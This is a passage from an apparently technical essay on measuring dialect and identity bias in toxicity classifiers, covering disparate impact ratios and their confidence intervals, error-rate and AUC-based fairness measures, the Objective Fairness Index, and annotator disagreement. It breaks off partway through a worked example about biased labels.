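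MinDiff's odd average ratios on the Hate aggregate (0.400 and 0.600) would make sense if six of its ten runs flagged every tweet, four flagged none, and the undefined ratios counted as 0 in the averages. This is an inference, though two other results in the paper support it. The reported accuracy of 93% doesn't fit, since a classifier that flagged nothing would achieve that, but the researchers may have calculated accuracy at a different cutoff from the other measures.

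The first is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of toxic tweets that are flagged). About 7% of the tweets in the Hate aggregate are hateful, so a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 7% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.0703 / 1.0703, or 0.131. A classifier that flags nothing scores 0. Six runs at 0.131 and four at 0 average 0.079 with a standard deviation of 0.068, the same figures that Halevy and colleagues report.

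The second comes from repeating the analysis with the stricter dialect cutoff of 0.8, which leaves only 66 AAE tweets in the test set. All the other classifiers' ratios changed, but MinDiff's two ratios and its error rates stayed exactly the same. They must stay the same if a run gives every tweet the same prediction, because then it doesn't matter which tweets count as AAE.

MinDiff's averages on the Toxic aggregate, 0.700 and 0.410, are also both below one. They are roughly what ten runs would give if six flagged nothing, three flagged everything and one did neither.

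Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving undefined ratios out of the average and reporting how many there were. If the inference is right, the Hate aggregate would then have averaged 1.0 for both ratios, with four undefined values for one and six for the other, and readers would have seen at once that the classifiers were useless.

### How much of a ratio is chance

The "±" figures in the paper show how much the results varied across the ten seeds. For the n-gram classifier on the Founta tweets, the unfavourable ratio is 3.398 ± 0.016. All ten runs used the same test tweets, so this narrow range leaves out the main source of uncertainty, which is that another sample of tweets would have given another ratio.

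The standard way to estimate this uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, and its logarithm is more symmetric. If p and q are the flag rates for n₁ AAE tweets and n₂ SAE tweets, the standard errors are

SE(ln DI_unfav) = √[ (1 − p)/(n₁p) + (1 − q)/(n₂q) ]

SE(ln DI_fav) = √[ p/(n₁(1 − p)) + q/(n₂(1 − q)) ]

A 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it.

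The Founta test set has 117 AAE tweets and about 9,000 SAE tweets. The n-gram classifier flagged 100 of the 117 AAE tweets. The standard error for the unfavourable ratio is √(0.0015 + 0.0003), or 0.042, so the interval is 3.13 to 3.69. For the favourable ratio, the standard error is √(0.0503 + 0.00004), or 0.224, and the interval is 0.13 to 0.30. The favourable ratio is much less certain because it depends mainly on the 17 AAE tweets that the classifier did not flag.

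Both intervals are far outside the acceptance band, so chance can't explain the disparity. However, the data can't show which classifier is fairest. On the Founta tweets, the favourable ratio is 0.180 for the ensemble and 0.166 for BERT with SOC, a difference of about one AAE tweet.

At the stricter dialect cutoff, a probability of at least 0.8, the Founta test set has only seven AAE tweets, and annotators marked six of them as toxic. BERT flagged those six but not the seventh, so its favourable ratio was 0.198. The formula gives an interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.2, which contains the entire acceptance band. The formula is crude when it depends on a single tweet, but even a better method could learn little from seven. In one of its ten runs, BERT with SOC flagged all seven, so its favourable ratio for that run was 0. Halevy and colleagues are right that the patterns at 0.8 look similar to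 those at 0.6, but for this dataset the similarity is weak evidence.

Ordinary platform traffic requires far more data, because flags are rare. Suppose that a classifier flags 2% of SAE posts and 2.5% of AAE posts, an unfavourable ratio of 1.25. The number of posts needed from each group to detect the difference with a probability of 80%, using the conventional 5% significance level, is approximately

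n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With these flag rates, n = 7.85 × 0.044 / 0.000025, or about 14,000 posts per group. That is more than twice the number of AAE tweets in the four collections that Halevy and colleagues merged. If the classifier flagged 6% of AAE posts, the disparity would be larger, and about 400 posts per group would be enough to detect it.

When many groups are compared, chance alone can also produce a large gap between the best and worst. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for ten language groups, each with 100 test cases. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 9.2 percentage points. If those two groups lie evenly on either side of 10%, their rates are about 5.4% and 14.6%, a ratio of 2.7. With 400 cases per group, the average gap was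 still 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results between groups many times to estimate the gap expected by chance, and reporting it next to the observed gap.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that changing the random seed used in fine-tuning could change the moderation decision on about 30% of texts. Two runs could flag each dialect at the same rate, and so have the same ratio, while flagging different people's posts.

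### Flag rates by dialect since 2024

More recent studies of dialect often publish average scores, error rates or differences, and only some of these can be turned into the two ratios.

The most useful recent data come from *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), which tested filters that screen requests to image generators. The study used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless SAE prompts in AAE and four other varieties of English. Each prompt has the same content in SAE and AAE, so the base rates are equal by design. A difference in flag rates can't come from one group's texts being more toxic, a possibility that makes the tweet datasets hard to interpret.

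They tested three filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. They report how many harmful and harmless prompts each filter flagged, so both ratios can be computed for any mixture. The table uses their own mixture, with 48% harmful prompts, and one with 2%, which is closer to ordinary traffic.

| Filter | Harmful prompts | AAE flag rate | SAE flag rate | DI_unfav | DI_fav |
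|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 48% | 59.1% | 42.5% | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| NSFW-T | 2% | 33.5% | 16.7% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| LatentGuard | 48% | 29.4% | 19.9% | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| LatentGuard | 2% | 9.0% | 4.5% | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI | 48% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI | 2% | 0.63% | 0.81% | 0.78 | 1.00 |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard flagged AAE prompts more often than SAE prompts, while OpenAI's endpoint flagged AAE prompts slightly less often. The endpoint's lower rate for AAE comes mostly from harmful prompts, of which it caught 30% in SAE and 27% in AAE. The 0.78 in the last row is unreliable because it depends partly on harmless prompts, and the endpoint flagged only five of those in SAE and two in AAE.

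For both open filters, the unfavourable ratio is about 2.0 when few prompts are harmful but below 1.5 when half are. The filters treat each prompt the same way in both mixtures. A ratio that a vendor measures on a balanced test set can therefore understate the disparity users experience on a platform.

In the 48% mixture, NSFW-T's unfavourable ratio was about 1.40 for Chicano English, as for AAE, but 0.93 for Jamaican English. To check whether the filters react to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the SAE prompts until these differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by a similarity model. The typos left NSFW-T's flag rate on harmless prompts almost unchanged, while AAE raised it by 17 percentage points. The main weakness is that no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. GPT-5.4 may have exaggerated the dialects, and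 the filters may react differently to AAE that people actually write.

Large language models also tend to judge AAE as more toxic when researchers use them to label text. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 short confrontational messages in both dialects. Eighteen of the 19 called the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The result rests on only 20 pairs of messages, and repeating the queries doesn't add new ones.

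Törnberg publishes the gap but not the two toxicity rates behind it, so neither ratio can be calculated. A gap of 9.1 points would give an unfavourable ratio of 5.6 if the models called 2% of the SAE messages toxic, but 1.18, which is inside the band, if they called 50% toxic. The second case may be closer to the truth, since Törnberg chose messages that express confrontation or frustration. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) has the same limitation. For 56 language models that judged 2,000 comments, half mentioning Black people and half mentioning white people, it gives only each model's accuracy and the gap in its flag rates.

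A ratio of average scores is even less like a ratio of flag rates. Ghimire reports that toxic-bert gave AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279 and SAE tweets 0.148, a ratio of 1.9. For the model's "identity hate" score, the averages are 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio of almost 9. Both averages are so far below any normal cutoff that their ratio is a poor indicator of how many tweets a moderator would flag.

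A difference between two scores affects the ratios only when the scores fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you". Perspective gave the two sentences 0.04 and 0.24, and one version of Detoxify, an open toxicity model, gave them 0.03 and 0.76. Both models scored the nonstandard spelling much higher, but at a cutoff of 0.7 only Detoxify would flag it, so the spelling would affect only Detoxify's ratios.

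Some studies compare texts about different groups, where a high flag rate affects what people can say about a group. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services on datasets that were half hateful and half harmless. In one dataset, whose hate speech was mostly implicit, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people (96%), although 200 of the 400 were harmless. Its error rates imply that it flagged about 52% of a general sample from the same dataset. The unfavourable ratio is therefore about 1.9 and the favourable ratio about 0.08.

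Sabadin and colleagues also tested several language models built to screen chatbot conversations, using public test cases in eleven languages. The harmless cases deliberately resemble hate speech (for example, posts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it), so flag rates on them are much higher than on ordinary posts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 26.2% of the harmless cases in English, 31.1% in Polish and 19.9% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. With English as the reference group, the unfavourable ratios are 1.19 for Polish and 0.76 for Hindi. The 95% interval for the Polish ratio, based on 418 Polish and 973 English cases, runs from 0.99 to 1.42, so the ratio could be inside or outside the band.

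The model flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi because it could barely process the language, not because it was more lenient. It also flagged only 23% of the implicitly hateful statements in Hindi, compared with 91% in English, so the people those statements attacked got little protection.

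## Equal flag rates and equal error rates

A classifier can rarely flag a group's texts because the group writes little abuse or because the classifier misses the abuse, as Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B did in Hindi. The disparate impact ratio is the same in both cases. Researchers with toxicity labels can tell the two apart, and they have developed several other fairness measures to do so. These measures often conflict with the ratio. If toxic texts are more common in one group than in another, no useful classifier can have both equal flag rates and equal error rates.

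### Three sources of a gap

A group's flag rate follows from its base rate and the classifier's two error rates:

flag rate = (1 − FNR) × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

A disparate impact ratio other than one can come from a difference between groups in base rate, FNR or FPR. In the invented example below, 5% of the reference group's posts are toxic, and the classifier misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

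| Group | Base rate | FNR | FPR | Flag rate | DI_unfav |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 5% | 20% | 5% | 8.75% | 1.00 |
| More toxic posts | 10% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 1.43 |
| More harmless posts flagged | 5% | 20% | 8.95% | 12.5% | 1.43 |
| No toxic posts missed | 5% | 0% | 5% | 9.75% | 1.11 |
| More toxic posts missed | 5% | 60% | 5% | 6.75% | 0.77 |

A group with twice as many toxic posts as the reference group has an unfavourable ratio of 1.43, outside the usual acceptance band, even though the classifier's error rates are the same for both groups. A group whose harmless posts are flagged almost twice as often as the reference group's has the same ratio. Flag rates alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

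The FNR affects the flag rate less than the FPR does because toxic posts are rare. With a base rate of 5%, raising the FPR by one percentage point raises the flag rate by 0.95 points, while lowering the FNR by one point raises it by only 0.05 points. A classifier that caught every toxic post from one group and missed a fifth of those from the other would have a flag-rate ratio of only 1.11.

A ratio of one also doesn't establish that error rates are equal. Suppose a classifier flags 8.75% of posts in each of two groups and misses 20% of the toxic posts in each, but 5% of posts are toxic in the first group and 2% in the second. Solving the formula for the FPR gives 5% for the first group and about 7.3% for the second. Out of every 1,000 posts from each group, the classifier wrongly flags about 48 in the first and 72 in the second.

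### Why flag rates and error rates can't both be equal

If a classifier has the same FNR and the same FPR in both groups, subtracting one group's flag rate from the other's gives

gap in flag rates = gap in base rates × (1 − FNR − FPR)

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) uses this relation to prove that the two kinds of equality conflict. When error rates are equal across groups, flag rates are also equal only if the base rates are equal or 1 − FNR equals the FPR. In the second case, the classifier flags toxic and harmless posts at the same rate, so it does no better than chance.

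They illustrate the conflict with an imaginary bank that uses a model to shortlist mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers and 10% of the young workers would repay on time. If the model shortlists 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups, it shortlists 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank can instead shortlist 30% of each group and still include 70% of those who would repay in both. But it then wrongly shortlists 26% of the young workers who wouldn't repay, compared with 10% of the experienced ones. To equalise the shortlisting rates and both error rates, it would have to shortlist 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, in both groups.

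The acceptance band doesn't require exactly equal flag rates, which leaves some room for compromise. If both groups have an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%, and the reference group's base rate is 5%, the unfavourable ratio stays at or below 1.2 as long as the other group's base rate is no higher than 7.3%.

In real data, base rates can differ by much more than that, especially between texts about different groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that annotators marked 8% of the Civil Comments collection as toxic, but 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality. A classifier with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5% on both sets would flag 11% of all comments and 26% of those that mention homosexuality, a ratio of 2.4.

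The ratio still provides some evidence about errors. If the error rates are equal and the classifier does better than chance, the unfavourable ratio can't be further from one than the ratio of the base rates. In the first example, the base rates differ by a factor of 2.0 but the flag rates by only 1.43, because wrongly flagged posts add about the same amount to both groups' flag rates. A ratio of 3.0 is compatible with equal error rates only if toxic posts are at least three times as common in one group. If that difference is implausible, there is reason to suspect that the error rates differ, even without labels. On the Toxic aggregate of Halevy and colleagues, BERT's ratio was higher than the ratio in the labels, so its error rates had to differ between the dialects, and they did.

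Equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable either. In the first example, 64% of flags are correct in the group with a 10% base rate, compared with 46% in the group with a 5% base rate. The conflict between equal error rates and equal reliability became famous through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Bargh and colleagues recount that COMPAS was fair when judged by how often its predictions were correct for each group, but that it wrongly labelled African American defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

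### Measures that use labels

The simplest label-based measures are gaps in the two error rates. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, take the absolute difference between two groups' FPRs and between their true positive rates (1 − FNR). When there are many groups, researchers often add up the absolute gaps between each group's FPR and the overall FPR. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists this sum as FPED, along with an equivalent for the FNR. These absolute values don't show which group is worse off. The sum also grows with the number of groups, so totals from studies that use different lists of identity terms aren't comparable.

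Error gaps, like flag rates, depend on the test data. Elsafoury and colleagues measured them on comments about different genders, races and religions, and then again after swapping identity words so that each group appeared in the same sentences. For RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the gap in true positive rates fell from 12.7 to 1.1 percentage points for race but rose from 3.0 to 16.0 for religion. Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that models look fairer on balanced data, which was true in 19 of their 27 comparisons, but the gap in true positive rates for religion widened for all three models.

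Some published error rates need checking, such as those in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019). The paper reports that several classifiers trained on Civil Comments missed toxic comments two to three times as often when the comments mentioned an identity. For one neural network, it gives FNRs of 8% for comments that mention an identity and 3% for the rest. These figures cannot be right, because the network's AUC was 0.76, and a classifier with FNRs that low and as few false positives as this one would have an AUC of at least 0.89. The paper probably divided the number of missed comments by the number of all comments instead of the number of toxic ones. If so, the network missed roughly half of the toxic comments in both groups, and most of the apparent gap came from the base rates of toxicity, which were 14.9% for comments that mention an identity and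 6.8% for the rest.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, and it requires no cutoff. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, adapted it into three measures for a group, with all other texts as the "background":

- **Subgroup AUC** compares the group's toxic texts with its harmless texts.
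- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic texts from the background with harmless texts from the group. A low value means that the group's harmless texts often outscore real abuse elsewhere, so they are likely to become false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless texts from the background with toxic texts from the group. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss the group's toxic texts.

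In a test on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for sentences containing the word "homosexual", so it could tell toxic sentences with that word from harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. A developer who looked only at the subgroup AUC would have missed this problem. In a later version, the BPSN AUC was 0.91.

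These measures became popular partly because they don't depend on each group's share of toxic texts. *HateXplain* (2020), a widely used hate speech dataset, adopted all three and averages each across ten communities. Their weakness is that an AUC summarises all cutoffs, while a platform uses only one. Borkan and colleagues simulated a model that scored one group's texts slightly higher than other texts. All three AUCs were at least 0.99, but some cutoffs would still have flagged the two sets of texts at very different rates.

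Calibration by group measures whether a score means the same thing for every group. If a model is well calibrated, about 85% of the texts it scores at 0.85 are toxic, whichever group they come from. Surana's study of Civil Comments used the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort texts into 15 bins by the model's confidence and average the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of texts in it.

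| Measure | What it compares | Needs a cutoff | Needs trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratios | How often the classifier flags, or lets through, each group's texts | Yes | No |
| FPR gap | How often it flags each group's harmless texts | Yes | Yes |
| FNR gap | How often it misses each group's toxic texts | Yes | Yes |
| Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | How well it ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, within a group or across groups | No | Yes |
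| Calibration by group | How well its scores match the actual share of toxic texts in each group | No | Yes |

Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption doesn't always hold.

Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine-learning practitioners to choose one of three toxicity classifiers for an imaginary social media platform. They saw overall accuracy, then accuracy on comments about particular groups, and then sentences that differed in a single identity word. The kind of fairness measure the practitioners were looking at affected which model they considered fair.

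### When one measure improves and another worsens

A May 2026 study by Surana shows how far these measures can diverge. Surana trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 comments in three ways. Standard training minimises the average error, reweighting counts comments from small groups more heavily, and group DRO keeps adjusting the weights during training to focus on whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

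The table gives the results for the 276 test comments that mention white people, the group with the largest gap in error rates under standard training.

| | Standard | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error rate above that of comments mentioning no identity, at a cutoff of 0.5 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
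| Calibration error above that of comments mentioning no identity | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments that scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both special methods made the model fairer as measured by BPSN AUC. But the gap in error rates barely changed, and at a cutoff of 0.9 the model flagged many more harmless comments than before. For example, reweighting raised the score of "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" from 0.68 to 0.99. An operator could remove some of these mistakes by choosing a new cutoff after retraining, but not those that score as high as real abuse.

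Group DRO nearly eliminated the calibration gap by making the model badly calibrated for everyone. The calibration error on comments that mention no identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Surana recommends reweighting as the more practical choice, partly for its "better calibration". Reweighting gave better overall calibration than Group DRO but worse than standard training, and it widened the calibration gap for all eight identities.

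Surana also tested abstention, in which the model leaves the comments with its least certain predictions unclassified and could pass them to a human. With standard training, setting aside the least certain 30% cut the error rate on the remaining comments from 5.35% to 0.75%. The error rate for comments that mention white people was still 11 points higher than for comments that mention no identity, because the model made many of those errors with high confidence. With Group DRO, abstention raised the error rate on the remaining comments. Sending only uncertain cases to human reviewers may therefore help some groups much less than others.

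These results come from one small model and few comments. Judging by the percentages in the last row, there were only about 180 harmless comments, so 10.4% is about 19 of them. The study also groups comments by the people they mention rather than by their authors, so it provides no evidence about dialect.

Flag rates and error rates can also disagree when groups are defined by who wrote the text. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested several methods for reducing bias and compared how often the resulting classifiers flagged tweets by African American and white authors. It could not compare error rates because the tweets had no toxicity labels. The methods did not consistently narrow the gap in flag rates, and the one that most reduced dialect bias on labelled data still left a large gap.

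### The Objective Fairness Index

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, try to repair the ratio by taking labels into account. They argue that a test which correctly identifies qualified people is not discriminatory under employment law, even if it selects groups at different rates. Their Objective Fairness Index therefore compares what each group received with what its labels suggest it should have received:

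OFI = (FP₁ − FN₁) / n₁ − (FP₂ − FN₂) / n₂

Here FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group, and n is the group's size. FP − FN equals the number of flagged texts minus the number of toxic ones, so the index is the gap in flag rates minus the gap in base rates. Briscoe and Gebremedhin assume that a positive prediction is a benefit, so the sign has to be reversed for toxicity classifiers.

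The main example resembles *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case over New Haven's discarded promotion exam. If the city uses the exam, the disparate impact ratio is 0.38 and the index is −0.06. If the city discards it, nobody is promoted, and the index is 0.22 because one group had more qualified candidates who were denied promotion. The index is further from zero when the exam is discarded, which matches the Supreme Court's view that discarding it was the greater wrong.

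Subtracting the base rates is a sensible idea, because it separates the classifier's contribution to a gap from the gap in the labels. For toxicity classifiers, however, the index has several problems:

- **Mistakes cancel out.** If a classifier wrongly flags 50 of a group's posts and misses 50 toxic ones, the group's score is zero, the same as with a perfect classifier. A wrongly flagged author gains nothing from someone else's abuse getting through.
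- **Equal error rates don't give an index of zero.** With an FNR of 20%, an FPR of 5% and base rates of 10% and 5%, the flag rates exceed the base rates by 2.5 and 3.75 points, so the index is −0.0125.
- **The threshold is too lenient.** Briscoe and Gebremedhin accept values between −0.3 and 0.3, which they derive from the spread of the index across all possible combinations of correct and wrong predictions. By this standard, even discarding the exam in their own example is unbiased. If 2% of posts in both groups are toxic, a classifier that flags 2% of SAE posts and 20% of AAE posts has an index of 0.18 and passes. They do recommend a stricter threshold where one expects better predictions.

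The index also requires labels, so it lacks the ratio's main advantage. Briscoe and Gebremedhin applied it to COMPAS and to predictions of who is employed, but not to toxicity. They present it as a complement to the ratio. An index near zero with a ratio far from one would suggest that the disparity comes from outside the algorithm.

### The ratio as a training target

Developers can also build the ratio into training. Raghavan and Kim describe this as changing the instruction from "find the most accurate model" to "find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least four-fifths". Training then meets the threshold in whatever way loses the least accuracy, and the resulting model may not be fairer.

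Suppose, as before, that a classifier has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5% in both groups. It flags 12.5% of posts from group A, where 10% of posts are toxic, and 8.75% of posts from group B, where 5% are. It could reach an unfavourable ratio of one in several ways:

- It could flag more harmless posts from group B. Its FPR there would rise from 5% to 8.95%, and it would wrongly flag 85 of every 1,000 posts instead of about 48.
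- It could miss more abuse from group A. Its FNR there would rise from 20% to 57.5%. Even to bring the ratio down to 1.2, it would have to miss 40% of the group's toxic posts.
- It could flag fewer harmless posts from group A, cutting its FPR there from 5% to 0.8%.

Only the last option helps the people the classifier wrongly flags, and it requires a better classifier. A developer who knew how to make that improvement would presumably make it for group B as well. The ratio would then rise to 1.83, because fewer mistakes bring the flag rates closer to the base rates, which differ by a factor of two. A training target based on the ratio would penalize this improvement.

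A classifier can also fall within the band unintentionally by making more mistakes, as the TF-IDF classifier did on the Davidson tweets. Developers who optimise for the ratio would be searching for such solutions on purpose. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model making purely random predictions passes any test that compares selection rates.

They argue that the same test works better for auditing a system after deployment than for designing one. Courts review past decisions about real applicants, and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Comparing selection rates is therefore a reasonable place to start, and a gap leads to questions about its cause. During development, firms usually have labels and can check much more. But if they optimise for the ratio, the trade-offs are made automatically, and the developers may never learn what caused the gap or which other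 models were available. Firms that only want to avoid lawsuits have little reason to find out. They can also choose a cutoff at which the selection rates match, even if the scores strongly favour one group.

One weakness of testing before deployment is that developers have to guess what future applicants will look like. Raghavan and Kim therefore want firms to keep comparing selection rates and also report overall accuracy, plus accuracy and calibration for each group. Passing such an audit should not protect a firm from later investigation.

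Part of this argument is weaker for content moderation. An employer can't observe the performance of people it never hired, but a platform can keep the posts it removed and have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts to estimate the FPR and FNR on real traffic. Estimating the FPR takes fairly few labels because most posts are harmless, while estimating the FNR takes a large sample to find enough toxic posts that the classifier missed. But if annotators are biased against AAE, the estimates will reflect that bias.

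### When equal flag rates are a reasonable goal

There is still a case for equal flag rates if the groups are equally likely to write toxic posts. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, distinguish between what a model should predict, such as whether a post is really abusive, and the label that stands in for it. They object to a model only if the gap between groups is larger in its predictions than in what it should predict, and they call this disparity amplification.

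The right test then depends on what one believes about the labels. Under the view called "We're All Equal", the groups do not really differ, so any gap in the labels is an error, any gap in predictions is too large, and the model should have equal flag rates. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are accurate, and equal error rates are enough to prevent amplification. This follows from the formula for the gap in flag rates, because the absolute value of 1 − FNR − FPR is at most one. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either view is exactly true in practice, and they propose a range of intermediate positions that depend on how biased the labels are.

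Their argument explains why reasonable people can disagree about a classifier with an unfavourable ratio of 1.43. Someone who thinks AAE and SAE authors are equally abusive will blame the classifier, while someone who trusts labels showing a twofold difference will not.

Researchers can sometimes create equal base rates instead of assuming them, as Kim and colleagues did with their rewritten prompts. But even with equal base rates, a ratio of one does not guarantee equal errors. If 5% of posts are toxic in both groups, a classifier with an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5% in one group, and an FNR of 58% and an FPR of 7% in the other, flags 8.75% of posts in both, so the ratio is exactly one. Yet it wrongly flags more of the second group's non-toxic posts and misses far more of its toxic ones.

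Yeom and Tschantz provide no algorithm for enforcing their criterion, because they think this would treat the symptom instead of the cause. They would instead investigate a failed test, since the fault may lie in the training method, the model's features or the labels. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) makes this more modest use of a test. It reweights the training examples to reduce racial bias, and only afterwards compares how often the classifier assigns each label to tweets in language associated with Black and white users.

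## When people disagree about what is toxic

Annotators often disagree about whether a post is toxic, and most datasets keep only one merged label. If annotators tend to misjudge one group's posts, error rates calculated from those labels will be wrong for that group. This is the main reason to use the disparate impact ratio, which can be calculated without labels. The ratio can reveal a disparity that doesn't show up in error rates, but researchers need other evidence to find its cause.

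### Telling annotators about the author's dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether annotators would label tweets differently if they knew the dialect. They recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections. The workers were asked whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

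One set of workers received no information about the tweet's author. A second set saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a proxy for the author's race. A third set was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. Five workers from each set judged each tweet. The table shows their answers for the AAE tweets.

| Information given | Yes, offensive to me | Yes, could offend someone | Maybe, could offend someone |
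|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

Thinking about the author's likely race cut the share of "yes" answers to the second question by 12 percentage points, a relative drop of almost 30%. Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings on this question, but only information about race did so on the first.

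The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so their content can't explain the change. The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right, though. Workers who knew the dialect may have understood the tweets better, since AAE speakers harmlessly use some words that outsiders find crude. But as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. They also note that about 75% of the workers were white.

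### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Annotators' politics and beliefs about race also affect their labels. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and another 173 rate a set of 571 posts. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). In the second, conservatives rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

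The results for AAE posts were weaker than those for anti-Black posts. In the first study, the correlation between racist beliefs and the racism ratings of AAE posts was only 0.09. The researchers had also expected white annotators to rate AAE posts as more toxic than Black annotators would, but they found no significant difference in either study. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore do little to change the labels on AAE posts.

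Large disagreements between groups can also cancel out. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of American annotators, made up of African American people, LGBTQ people and a control group who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. On 12.4% of the comments, the average ratings of the African American pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. But the disagreements ran in both directions, and the control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, a difference that could be due to chance. The control pool was slightly more likely to see insults and less likely to see threats. The comments often mentioned African American or LGBTQ people but were not selected for dialect, so the study is weak evidence about AAE.

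In other data, one set of annotators tends to give higher toxicity ratings than the other. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains labels for 6,822 short texts about eight groups, most with a surrounding conversation written by a language model. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each text. The two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of the texts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did for texts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ratings for texts about Asian people.

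Annotator disagreement and bias are different things. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that for some pairings of annotator group and target group, annotators often disagreed but their errors balanced out. In other pairings, annotators strongly agreed but were heavily biased. A disparate impact ratio can detect biased labels only if the bias affects one group more than the other. A dataset with high agreement could produce a worse ratio than one with low agreement.

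Demographic groups also explain only some of the disagreement. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, analysed four datasets and found that race and gender consistently explained some of the split opinions. But in the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments had split opinions that no grouping of the annotators could explain. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the most consistent predictors of a toxicity label were annotators' views of the post itself, such as whether they thought a platform should remove it. This finding is nearly circular, since people presumably want to remove posts because they find them toxic, but it does suggest that race or age is a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

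### The argument for a measure without labels

The case for the disparate impact ratio has four steps:

1. Annotators wrongly label one group's harmless posts as toxic more often than another's.
2. Error rates that researchers compute from those labels inherit the bias.
3. The ratio compares predictions and uses no labels.
4. The ratio can therefore reveal a disparity that the error rates hide.

Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts, and 100 posts in each group are truly toxic. Annotators label all the toxic posts correctly, but they also mark 20% of group A's harmless posts as toxic. A classifier then copies the labels perfectly.

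| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts labelled toxic | 180 | 0 |
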